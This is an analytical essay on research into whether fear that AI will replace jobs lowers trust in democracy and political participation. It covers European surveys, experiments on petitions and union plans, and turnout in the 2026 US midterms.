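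Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher Democratic share. Moderate voters in counties with growing demand for AI skills were less likely to be unemployed and more likely to approve of Joe Biden, the Democratic president at the time, so they may have rewarded his party for a good local economy. AI jobs may also have attracted graduates, who lean towards the Democrats. Neither explanation involves fear of losing a job, and the study reports no effect on turnout. The higher share could mean that Democrats voted more, that Republicans voted less or that people switched.

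The design is also weaker than the one for robots. Antoniades and colleagues weight the change in AI advertisements by each occupation's share of local jobs, as in a shift-share design, but they measure that change within the county instead of nationally. A county that was booming for other reasons might both advertise more AI jobs and reward the party in power. The researchers point out that ChatGPT's release took people by surprise and that AI advertisements had no such effect between 2016 and 2020. Even so, 3.4 points is a very large effect for such a small change in hiring.

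The study does show that hiring for AI skills did not cluster in the old industrial regions of the Midwest, and that it was unrelated or negatively related to earlier exposure to robots and Chinese imports. If AI starts to displace office workers, the losses may also fall on cities and suburbs where residents vote regularly and parties already compete. Campaigns would then have more reason to advertise there than they had in factory towns.

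Automation might not seem inevitable to these workers either. The participants in the 2021 experiment read about a factory, and most of them worked elsewhere. A programmer who understands how the software works and knows which company sells it might think that government could regulate it, or might just as easily conclude that nobody can stop it.

Researchers will struggle to repeat the robot study for AI. They could estimate the effect of robots because some towns built cars and others did not, whereas almost every American county has clerks, accountants and office managers. The effect on turnout also emerged over eight-year periods. Only one presidential election, in 2024, has taken place since ChatGPT appeared, and an eight-year comparison starting with that election won't be possible until 2032.

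## Do people who believe AI replaces jobs take less part in politics?

The most direct evidence comes from *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026), which combines a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries with one experiment in Britain and another in the United States. In the survey, people who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. In the experiments, people who read that AI would replace jobs reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future developments in AI than people who read that it would create jobs.

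### The European survey

*AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026) reports that the survey took place in April and May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. People answered on a five-point scale, with higher numbers for the view that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. The average was 3.16, which is quite close to the midpoint of 3, although ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* describes it as well above. The average would be the same if 58% of people had chosen 4 and 42% had chosen 2. Europeans leaned towards pessimism in 2021, but a large minority did not share it.

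Pessimism did not grow when generative AI arrived. In spring 2024, 66% of EU citizens thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, according to Verian's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, compared with 72% five years earlier, according to Euronews (2025). Many people think AI is bad for jobs but good in other ways, since 62% of EU citizens in Verian's analysis expected it to help the economy. Because answers vary with the wording of the question, as *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* points out, the 2024 percentages cannot be compared directly with the 2021 average.

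Engagement with technology is much narrower than participation in politics. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) gives discussions, civic participation and helping to design technology policy as examples. The survey was almost certainly Special Eurobarometer 516, which the European Commission ran in the same two months. Its EU sample of 26,827 would leave about 10,250 people for the other 11 countries, or a little over 900 each, which is a normal size for such surveys. Eurobarometer's *What Europeans think about science and technology* shows how many EU citizens took part in each way:

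| Activity | Share of EU citizens |
|---|---|
| Talking about science and technology with family or friends | 55% |
| Signing petitions or joining demonstrations on these subjects | 19% |
| Attending public meetings or debates | 14% |
| Taking an active part in scientific projects | 12% |
| Contacting public authorities or political leaders | 8% |

Under this measure, someone who signs a petition against a vaccine counts as engaged, but someone who spends every weekend campaigning for a party on housing and pensions does not. Because 92% of people never contact an official about technology, fear of AI could make at most 8% stop doing so.

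The Commission asked about obstacles to engagement when it repeated the survey in autumn 2024. According to ERA Portal Austria (2025), 40% of respondents mentioned lack of time, 37% lack of interest and 36% lack of knowledge. These reasons have nothing to do with AI or jobs, but they could still produce a link between pessimism and low engagement, because people with little interest in technology may know AI mainly from headlines about layoffs.

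### Distrust may come first

Granulo and colleagues adjusted their survey results for respondents' attitudes to technology, politics and social background, so age or dislike of technology, for example, is less likely to explain the link. The adjustment does not show that beliefs about AI came first. Suppose a town's hospital closes after politicians promised to keep it open. A resident who stops trusting politicians may also stop going to public meetings and assume that the benefits of AI will go to other people. Her survey answers would look like those of someone whose beliefs about AI had put them off politics.

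Even weak links of this kind would be statistically significant in such a large sample. In a simple random sample of 37,079 people, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough. If general gloominess has a correlation of 0.3 with pessimism about AI and −0.3 with political engagement, pessimism and engagement will have a correlation of −0.09 even if neither affects the other. Statistical significance is therefore weak evidence of an effect here, and the conclusion depends on how well the adjustments captured people's general outlook. Adjustments can also hide a real effect. If pessimism about AI lowers engagement by making people distrust politicians, adjusting for something close to that distrust removes part of the effect.

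Another difficulty is that the survey took place during the pandemic, which forced changes in how interviewers collected the answers, according to GESIS's *Eurobarometer 95.2 April-May 2021 ZA No. 7782*, an entry in a German archive of social-science data. People who had lost work during the lockdowns could have been gloomier about jobs and angrier at their governments than usual. A survey from a normal year might find a weaker link, or a stronger one now that many people have used AI themselves.

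### Two versions of the future

The experiments address this problem by randomly assigning participants to read one of two scenarios. In the labour-replacing frame, AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and in the labour-creating frame it creates more than it eliminates. Granulo and colleagues recruited nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. A preprint of the paper relied on a single American experiment with 400 people, so the published evidence is much stronger. The British and American results also agree.

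The size of the effect is less clear. ScienceBlog calls it "very large", but neither university's announcement does. By one common convention, a very large difference is about 1.2 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the job-creating text would be more willing to engage than a randomly chosen reader of the job-replacing text about 80 times out of 100. But with 600 people in each group, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations is enough for statistical significance, and the figure would then be only 53 times out of 100. A significant result in both countries is good evidence that the effect exists, but it is compatible with either size.

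If the effect really is very large, the way participants answered may explain it. They read about a possible future and reported an "erosion" of trust. Some may have judged how much trust would suffer in that future, while their own trust stayed the same. People readily say that mass unemployment would be bad for democracy, but it would be much more surprising if a short text changed how much they trust parliament today.

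### Does pessimism discourage people, or does optimism encourage them?

The experiments compare bad news with good news. A neutral text, or no text at all, would show where people started. Suppose the average willingness to engage is 3.0 among people who read the replacing text and 3.4 among people who read the creating text. These invented numbers fit three quite different stories:

| Average in a neutral group | Effect of the replacing text | Effect of the creating text |
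|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | −0.4 | None |
| 3.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3.0 | None | +0.4 |

In the first case, hearing about job losses makes people less willing to take part in politics. In the last, it has no effect, and hearing that AI will create work makes them more willing. The researchers' warning about public debate implies the first case. But the lower two rows are somewhat more likely, because most people already lean towards thinking that AI replaces jobs, and a text that repeats what they believe has less room to change their answers than one that contradicts it. Aytaç and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their experiment on blame by giving a third of the participants nothing to read.

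The outcome is also ambiguous. A person who has just read that AI will create jobs may find "engaging with AI" attractive, as they would joining any promising project. A person who has read that it will destroy jobs may want nothing to do with it, but might still vote for a candidate who promised to ban it. Both would be answering honestly, but the difference between their answers would be weak evidence of whether either had withdrawn from politics.

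The results also don't concern voting. ScienceBlog's article opens with a reader who worries about AI and then skips a local election, but the journalist invented that example. The participants only stated their intentions, minutes after reading a text, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. To find out whether people withdraw from politics, researchers would have to record something that takes effort, such as signing a real petition.

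Granulo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the political consequences of the belief and not the psychology behind it, according to the University of Vienna. Raff suggests that because AI will change the whole economy, people who expect it to replace workers may lose confidence in the whole political system, but he says this needs more research. That loss of confidence might also explain why trust in democracy fell along with willingness to engage, though a scenario that put readers in a bad mood could have lowered both.

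### Would it help to stress democratic choice?

Granulo thinks the damage is reversible. In his view, the experiments suggest that people's beliefs about AI and jobs are not fixed, and governments could change them by stressing that voters can shape the future of AI. This fits the robot research, in which half the people who read about layoffs caused by technology thought nobody could have prevented them. If that sense of inevitability keeps people out of politics, telling them they can shape AI would address the belief responsible.

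But the experiments did not test this message. The two texts differed in how many jobs AI would leave, while the suggested message is about who decides how AI is used. A test of it would give everyone the same forecast of job losses and tell half of them that laws and elections can affect how employers use AI. If that half became more willing to take part in politics than the other half, the message would work even for people who remain pessimistic about jobs, which matters because the forecast might be correct.

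The message could also fail. If people learn that government could protect their jobs but see that it has not, some would vote in protest, while others might give up on politicians altogether. An experiment would have to measure both reactions over more than one session, because people will only believe a promise of democratic control if they later see that they have some.

The experiments tested a simpler remedy, telling people that AI will create jobs. Companies that sell AI would be happy to spread that message. It might well make people more willing to engage, but the people it attracted would have stopped worrying, so they would have less reason to ask for protection.

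### Jobs in general and one's own job

Marta, the hairdresser, could think that AI will destroy millions of jobs and still expect to keep her own. Granulo and colleagues measured the first belief, which is closer to societal concern than to fear of automation. The difference matters less if societal concern and fear of automation are strongly correlated.

Titelman and Prieto (2024), in *The Robots are Coming for Our Jobs*, measured both beliefs in a 2020 survey of more than 20,000 people in 18 Latin American countries. Respondents were asked whether robots would take their own job within ten years, and whether AI and robots would eliminate more jobs than they create. The second belief is almost the same as the one Granulo and colleagues studied. The correlation between the answers was 0.53, so each accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the other. People with a university education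 were less afraid for their own jobs, while people with higher incomes were more worried about jobs in general. Among people equally worried about their own jobs, those who were more pessimistic about jobs in general were more confident that they could handle new technology at work.

Fear for one's own job and belief in general job losses have a correlation of 0.53, so a study of one is an imprecise guide to the other. If fear for one's own job has a correlation of −0.10 with political participation, and belief in general job losses is related to participation only because frightened people tend to hold it, that belief would have a correlation of about −0.05 with participation. Researchers who measured only that belief would underestimate the effect of fear by about half. They could also find an effect unrelated to fear, if people withdraw from politics because they dislike where society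 is going.

Worry about one's own situation seems to have a stronger effect on political mistrust than worry about the whole economy, according to Titelman and Prieto's summary of studies of economic insecurity in general. Automation may be a partial exception. They cite 2019 research by Granulo, Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni, in which people objected more to robots replacing other workers than to robots replacing themselves. Losing their own job to a robot threatened people's self-image less than losing it to another person, but it made them more worried about their economic future.

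In Latin America, people with either kind of worry tended to have more authoritarian attitudes, meaning they were more willing to accept an undemocratic government if it solved problems. Those who worried about their own jobs also tended to hold more left-wing views, mainly if they felt economically insecure. Neither pattern shows that people took less part in politics. Voters who are dissatisfied with democracy may turn out in large numbers for a leader who promises to end it, so falling satisfaction with democracy is poor evidence of falling participation.

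Exposure to AI also does not reliably predict fear of it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes from Western European evidence that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to improve their pay and prospects. Yet in the American survey by Hartley and colleagues, more exposed workers were more afraid. The same person can have both attitudes. A translator, for example, may expect AI to double her output and income if she keeps her job, but also think her agency will need fewer translators.

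People's political views can change even when their fear for their own jobs does not. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 British adults direct experience of generative AI. These participants did not become more worried about their own jobs, and they liked the technology more, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. A survey measuring only perceived job risk would have missed this change in policy views.

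### Workers who think the system is rigged

A newer study, *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), comes closer to measuring personal fear because it covers respondents' own industries. It surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with extra questions in Britain about trust in institutions. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs and working conditions in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the political system is "rigged". Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which develops AI and supported the survey.

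He thinks the reaction depends on what people get from their work. The survey asked how important pay, benefits, purpose, learning, contributing to society, belonging, socialising and recognition were to each worker. Jacobs then sorted the workers by their highest score:

- 33% were mainly motivated by the work itself.
- 26% were mainly motivated by pay and benefits.
- 23% were mainly motivated by the company of other people.
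- 17% were mainly motivated by status.

The sorting is rough because about a third of the workers gave their top score to two or three motives, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those motives was rarest at that score. He got similar results without this rule. The proportions were also much the same at all income levels.

Workers motivated by pay were the most hostile at baseline, with the most negative view of AI's political effects and the strongest desire to dismantle existing institutions. Hostility was higher among workers who expected serious harm in their industry, and this difference was largest in the other three groups. For example, a teacher who loves her work may be fairly content with the political system until she thinks AI will take her job.

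Jacobs explains this with a formula for the yearly payment that would persuade someone to give up their job:

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

M is the person's pay. N_W is what they get from working besides money, such as purpose, company and status, and N_NW is how much of this they would have without the job. Dividing the difference between N_W and N_NW by α, the value they place on an extra dollar, converts it into money. If Marta earns $36,000 a year and values the pride and company she would lose by stopping work at $9,000 a year, T* is $45,000, or 125% of her pay. If AI took her job and the government replaced all her wages, she would still consider herself $9,000 a year worse off.

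Many workers are in that position. A fifth of those surveyed would not leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Jacobs thinks this helps explain why welfare payments have not stopped workers who lose out to technology from turning to anti-establishment parties. It would also mean that a candidate who promised generous benefits would give Marta much less reason to vote than one who promised to save her job.

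People who thought AI was likely to automate their job would accept a smaller payment to give it up, lower by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. They may already feel less attached to a job they expect to lose. Jacobs warns, however, that caring less about a job could instead lead people to see it as threatened, or that pessimistic people might give gloomier answers to both questions. The same caution applies to the belief that the system is rigged, since people who already hold it may expect employers to use AI against them.

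Workers who think the system is rigged have low external efficacy but also someone to blame, so they could either stop voting or vote for a party that promises to break up the system. To find out which is happening with AI, researchers would have to ask workers about their jobs before an election and check the same workers' voting records afterward.

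## Experiments on petitions, unions and policy demands

Willingness to sign a particular petition is a more concrete measure of participation than willingness to "engage" with AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) offered petitions to 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Pessimism about jobs made them want more government action but had no clear effect on whether they would sign. Other researchers have asked workers about joining a union, or about taxes and rules for AI. Their results differ from the fall in engagement that Granulo and colleagues found.

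### A politician's speech and a petition

The participants knew little about how language models work. Only 24% picked the right description from a list of three, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Still, about two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Battiston and colleagues then randomly chose 3,304 people to read nothing and gave everyone else one of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, he predicted fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches.

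Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition (17% the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one). The table shows how much each speech changed these answers, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
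| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8, not significant |

In the paper's table, only the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign. The true effect of the pessimistic speech could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 3.3. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", could suggest that frightening people about AI discourages political participation, but these results don't support that conclusion.

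The optimistic speech reduced support mainly for the petition to protect workers, and the balanced speech reduced support mainly for the petition to promote AI. This suggests that people were less willing to sign because the speeches gave them less reason to, not because they had lost faith in politics. Someone who has just heard that AI will create jobs has less reason to demand protection, and someone who has just heard about its drawbacks has less reason to promote it.

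When each country was analysed separately, the fall in signing was significant only in the United States, where it was about 5 points for either speech. It was between 1 and 3 points in Germany and Italy, and the difference between countries could be due to chance. Among people who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the speech, the falls were roughly twice as large, but the pessimistic speech still had no significant effect.

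### Who responded to the warning

The pessimistic speech did make some people more willing to sign. The increase was 6.7 points among people over 65 and 5.1 points among people not in employment, education or training. The second group makes up a third of the sample, far too many to be only the unemployed, so it must include many pensioners, who have no jobs to lose to AI. In occupations highly exposed to AI, the speech moved some people towards the pessimistic petition but barely changed the total willing to sign.

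Battiston and colleagues looked at a dozen subgroups, and a few would probably differ by chance. Still, the pattern fits societal concern better than fear of automation. None of the speeches significantly changed people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology within five years. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a politician talking about the country's jobs, but it provides little evidence about how they react when they fear for their own.

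The effects on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed, which may have outweighed the effect of reading three paragraphs by an invented politician. Real campaigns repeat their messages for months, so a single reading is a poor test of their effects.

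### Saying yes and signing

About 43% of all participants, whichever speech they had read, said they would sign a petition. Only 320 people did, which is about 3% of participants and roughly one in 15 of those who had said yes.

Some of this gap comes from the study's design. The polling company did not allow a link to Change.org beside the question, so participants had to wait until the end of the survey. They then had to leave an anonymous survey for a public website, though the researchers had put about 30 fake signatures on each petition so that early signers would not worry about being identified. But organisers of real petitions face similar and usually worse obstacles. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, which seems much too high because their participants had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on the subject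 and then received a link.

Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The optimistic petition had received about a quarter of the stated support in the group that read nothing. People who wanted at least some protection for workers seem to have been more likely to actually sign, though this is based on only 320 signatures.

The gap also makes it almost impossible to measure how the speeches affected real participation. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches. Even with matched data, if one willing person in 15 signs, a three-point fall in willingness would lower the signing rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Detecting that would take more than 100,000 people in each group. The people a short speech dissuaded were also probably the least likely to have signed anyway.

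The gap is consistent with people sincerely wanting politicians to act, since they can want a law and still spend their time on things that matter more to them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low when asked to compare it with others. In the follow-up survey, half the participants said they had become politically active on AI and automation or would do so, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues, which legislators do not hear.

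### Fear of one's own job loss and the union

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 US workers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, 2022). The average answer was 35%. About 18% saw no risk, and 3% were certain they would lose it.

Half the workers then received a figure for their occupation, with a note on how far it was above or below their guess. A cashier who had guessed 10% and then saw 65% would have received bad news of 55 points. The figures were averages of what workers in similar jobs had guessed in an earlier survey, not forecasts, although half of those who saw them were told that they came from expert economists at Oxford.

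Workers who learned that the risk of automation was up to 50 points higher than they had thought put their chance of joining or staying in a union 2.8 points higher than workers who received no figure. Learning that the risk was lower than they had thought made no difference. Workers who had underestimated the risk by 50 points or more put their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher. These workers also wanted an average income tax about 4 points higher and were 10 points more likely to call inequality a problem, but they were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. These results suggest that frightened workers look to unions and the state for help before they try to protect themselves.

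The union result calls for some caution. Workers who received no figure put their chance of joining or staying in a union at 49% on average, although only about one in ten US workers belonged to one. Many workers also have no union at their workplace to join. And Golin and Rauh did not ask workers to estimate their own risk again after showing them the figure, so they could not measure how much the bad news had increased workers' fear.

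### Joining a union but not voting

The same workers also said whom they would vote for in the next presidential election, or that they would not vote. Golin and Rauh compared workers with similar age, education, earnings, occupation and personality, including how much they described themselves as worriers. Workers who were certain of losing their job to automation were 6 percentage points more likely to plan not to vote than those who saw no risk. Among workers who received no figure, 11% planned not to vote. Workers certain of losing their job also put their chance of joining or staying in a union 13.5 points higher.

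The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that fear causes the abstention. Seeing a figure 100 points above their own guess, the largest possible gap, raised workers' chance of planning not to vote by an estimated 5.1 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of 11. For a gap of 20 points, the estimated rise is about one point. Golin and Rauh write in their introduction that bad news makes people less likely to want to vote, but their detailed results suggest this without establishing it.

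Fearful workers gave higher answers to almost everything, and were more likely to plan to retrain, to call themselves anti-elite and to trust politicians to do the right thing. Anti-elite feeling and trust in politicians do not usually go together, so some people may tend to choose high numbers and agree with statements regardless of the question. That habit would exaggerate the link between fear and union plans. It is less likely to explain the link with not voting, because workers picked that answer from a list. The higher trust among fearful workers also fits poorly with the theory that fear keeps people from voting by convincing them that politicians will not help.

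### Using AI, or watching it do your job

Information about risk is abstract, and people may react differently when they see what the technology can do. In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues gave their British participants, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts, three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

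Using ChatGPT did not change people's fear for their own jobs on average. It made them 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. But they were more supportive of government training for workers, and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to gain from AI themselves but thought others would lose. Fear did rise among people without a degree. In the ChatGPT group, 14% of them thought they would probably lose their job for lack of technological skills, compared with 6% in the other group.

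Everyone in the sample had signed up for ChatGPT within months of its release, and such people may have felt safely ahead of their colleagues. Using a helpful tool for half an hour is also different from watching it improve for three years. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* warns that perceived personal risk may rise as companies use AI more widely. That may already have happened in the United States, where Hartley and colleagues found more fear among people who used AI for more hours a week.

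In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished paper, Anelli, Colantone and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task that people in their occupation perform most often. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier experiment in Spain, where information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. They also cite work by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences.

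Frightened workers' demands are hard to predict. The workers in the study by Golin and Rauh wanted higher taxes and transfers, but their views on taxing robots barely changed. Higher benefits would help people who lose their jobs but leave companies free to develop and use AI as they like. Only demands for restrictions would give the public more control over the technology.

### Do the experiments conflict?

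| Study | What people read | Compared with | Whose jobs | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granulo and colleagues | AI destroys more jobs than it creates | AI creates more jobs than it destroys | The country's | Lower |
| Battiston and colleagues | A pessimistic speech with a promise to protect workers | No speech | The country's | No clear change |
| Battiston and colleagues | The same pessimistic speech | An optimistic speech | The country's | Higher |
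| Golin and Rauh | A risk figure much higher than their own guess | No figure | Their own | Higher for unions, perhaps lower for voting |

In the petition experiment, people who read the pessimistic speech were 3.8 points more willing to sign than people who read the optimistic one, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points by a rough calculation from the group sizes. This is the opposite of what Granulo and colleagues found when they compared bad news with good news, so the lack of a neutral group in their experiments does not explain the disagreement.

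The difference in outcomes is a better explanation. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may not want to "engage" with it but can still sign a petition demanding protection for workers. A union also gives a worried worker a way to resist.

The pessimistic speech also came from a politician who promised to do something. In the experiments by Granulo and colleagues, people who read the bleaker forecast could easily have concluded that the losses were unavoidable. In the blame experiment, too, unemployed people became more willing to vote after reading a text that blamed politicians. Pessimism may discourage people mainly when nobody offers them a remedy. That would reconcile most of these results, but it is a guess, because none of the experiments varied the promise while keeping the forecast the same.

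The kind of concern probably matters as well. A union protects particular jobs, so it suits people who fear for their own, while a national petition suits people worried about other workers. The second concern is much more common. In an older Pew survey cited by the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, about three in four employed adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about a third expected a major impact on their own work.

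Jacobs found that workers motivated mainly by pay worried most about AI's effects on society, while those motivated by a sense of community or by status worried more about their own jobs. News about national job losses might therefore persuade workers motivated by pay to sign a petition but have little effect on a status-conscious manager, who would take more notice if a union official asked about her own department.

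## Job fears in the politics of 2025 and 2026

The experiments on speeches and petitions mostly measured what people intended to do just after reading a text. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 showed what people did after months of real news about AI and layoffs. Turnout was among the highest for a midterm in a century, so fear of AI did not cause a collapse in voting. But few voters treated AI as their main concern, and much of the argument about it concerned electricity, land and water. Workers in Europe and America fought over jobs more directly, through strikes and union ballots.

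### Widespread worry, low priority

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question was about work, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people think their jobs are at risk. A parent may think AI is moving too fast because of homework or chatbots, for example, and still feel safe in her job.

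Far fewer people ranked AI among their top voting issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a second AP-NORC poll, of 1,119 adults, and a Gallup poll of registered voters, both from October. In July the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports what senior congressional staff expected in April.

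| Who answered | Question | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (AP-NORC, October) | Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | AI, 35% | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69% |
| Registered voters (Gallup, October) | Is this extremely important to your vote for Congress? | Data-centre construction, 30% | Iran war, 47% |
| Registered voters (Pew, July) | Which one issue should candidates talk about? | Under 4% | All economic answers together, 29% |
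| Senior congressional staff (Punchbowl, April) | Which three issues will matter most to voters? | AI and data centres, 6% | Inflation and living costs, 93% |

Much of the gap between 35% and under 4% arises because people could name several issues to AP-NORC but only one to Pew. Someone who fears losing her job to AI might also answer "the economy", which 84% of registered voters called very important to their vote in another Pew survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). A low score for AI could therefore hide some fear for jobs.

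Probably few of the 29% who gave Pew an economic answer named jobs. Living costs accounted for 15 of those 29 points, the economy in general for 7 and taxes for 4, which leaves about three points for all other economic worries, including jobs.

### Who voted

About 49% of eligible Americans voted in the 2026 midterms, according to Washington Post figures in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). The political scientist Michael McDonald ranks this turnout second only to 2018 among midterms since 1914, according to Political Wire's *Surprising Turnout Rates in 2026 Midterms* (2026). Turnout was about 46% in the 2022 midterms, which took place before ChatGPT appeared. Democrats won both houses of Congress in 2026.

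Trump is a more obvious explanation for the high turnout than AI. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues surveyed 5,062 adults about a month before the election for *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026). Trump's approval was 30%, and 44% of registered voters saw their vote as a vote against him. Supporters of Democratic candidates were 17 points more likely than supporters of Republican ones to call themselves extremely motivated. The only midterm since 1914 with higher turnout was in 2018, also under Trump and four years before the release of ChatGPT. In the AP's survey of voters, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

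Young people deserve particular attention because the clearest signs of harm from AI are in their job market. In the autumn of 2025, 59% of 18- to 29-year-olds in the Harvard Youth Poll saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. A year later, only 33% of respondents to the same poll said they would definitely vote, down from 40% before both the 2018 and 2022 midterms, according to Yang and Xu (2026) in *Economic anxiety, political doubts shape young Americans' midterm choices*, written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. These figures alone don't show that fear of AI made young people less likely to plan to vote.

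The decline does not show that fear of AI kept young people from voting. Young Americans had other reasons to be put off, as 66% of registered young voters disapproved of congressional Democrats and 74% of congressional Republicans. Stated intentions are also a poor forecast of turnout. The same 40% figure came before youth turnout of about 28% in 2018 and 23% in 2022. After the 2026 midterms, Suzuki (2026) described a near-record number of young voters.

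The early figures on age do not settle how many young people voted. *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026), by CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, reports that people under 30 cast 10% of the votes, down from 12% in 2022. As CIRCLE points out, their share can fall simply because more older people voted. By my rough calculation, these shares imply that youth turnout fell by about three points if people under 30 are a fifth of eligible voters. But the shares come from polls, and a one-point error in the share changes the estimate of youth turnout by about two and a half points, so polling error could easily explain the apparent fall.

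Two of the young people Yang and Xu interviewed had similar money worries but made opposite choices about voting, and neither mentioned AI. Jordan Collins, a 23-year-old business student in California, felt the strain of petrol prices but found politics messy, knew little about it and decided not to vote. Kaleigh Kelly, a 20-year-old in New York, didn't expect ever to be able to afford a house. He doesn't usually vote but said he felt he had to this year, although he had no preferred party.

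### How high turnout could hide withdrawal

Turnout rose in 2026, but it might have risen more without fear of AI. In the invented figures below, a quarter of workers fear losing their jobs to AI and the rest do not.

| | Turnout in 2022 | Turnout in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who fear AI | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Other workers | 50% | 54% | +4 |
| All workers | 49% | 52.25% | +3.25 |

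Turnout rose in both groups. If fearful workers would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else, fear lowered their turnout by three points. The bottom row alone doesn't show this. It would be the same if turnout had risen by seven points among fearful workers and two points among the rest, which would be mobilisation.

Without a comparison group, the high turnout rules out only very large effects of fear on voting. If a quarter of the electorate fears AI and that fear makes them two percentage points less likely to vote, national turnout falls by half a point, much less than it commonly changes from one midterm to the next. Fear could have lowered national turnout by ten points only if underlying enthusiasm had been unprecedented for a modern midterm.

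A real comparison would need a record of workers' fears from before the election and their voting records from both years. It could still mislead, because if Democrats fear AI more than Republicans do, fear would seem to have raised turnout in 2026 when Democrats were simply keener to vote. Researchers would have to compare people within the same party, and ideally check whether fearful and other workers already voted at different rates in 2018, before generative AI.

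### AI on the campaign trail

Some candidates offered voters a remedy, which the experiments suggest may matter. The clearest case was Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he called AI the most important issue of the closing campaign and tied it explicitly to jobs and affordability. But he also used Elon Musk's political spending to attack his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, so jobs were not the only issue even in this race. By contrast, two rival AI groups spent more than $50 million through their political committees, largely on advertisements that did not mention AI.

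Democrats tested the issue more directly in four swing districts. *Democrats to weaponize AI in 4 swing House races* (Curi, 2026) describes a $4 million campaign by the group Tomorrow Together against the Republicans Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan. The advertisements attacked them for voting in May 2025 to block state AI laws. The vote was on an entire budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium, which the Senate later removed.

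In surveys the group commissioned, majorities in all four districts said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote. Voters trusted Democrats more to hold AI executives accountable, by seven to ten points. Respondents favoured making data centres cover utility costs, making AI companies liable for harm and protecting consumers. These measures would control the companies, but none would directly stop employers from replacing staff with AI.

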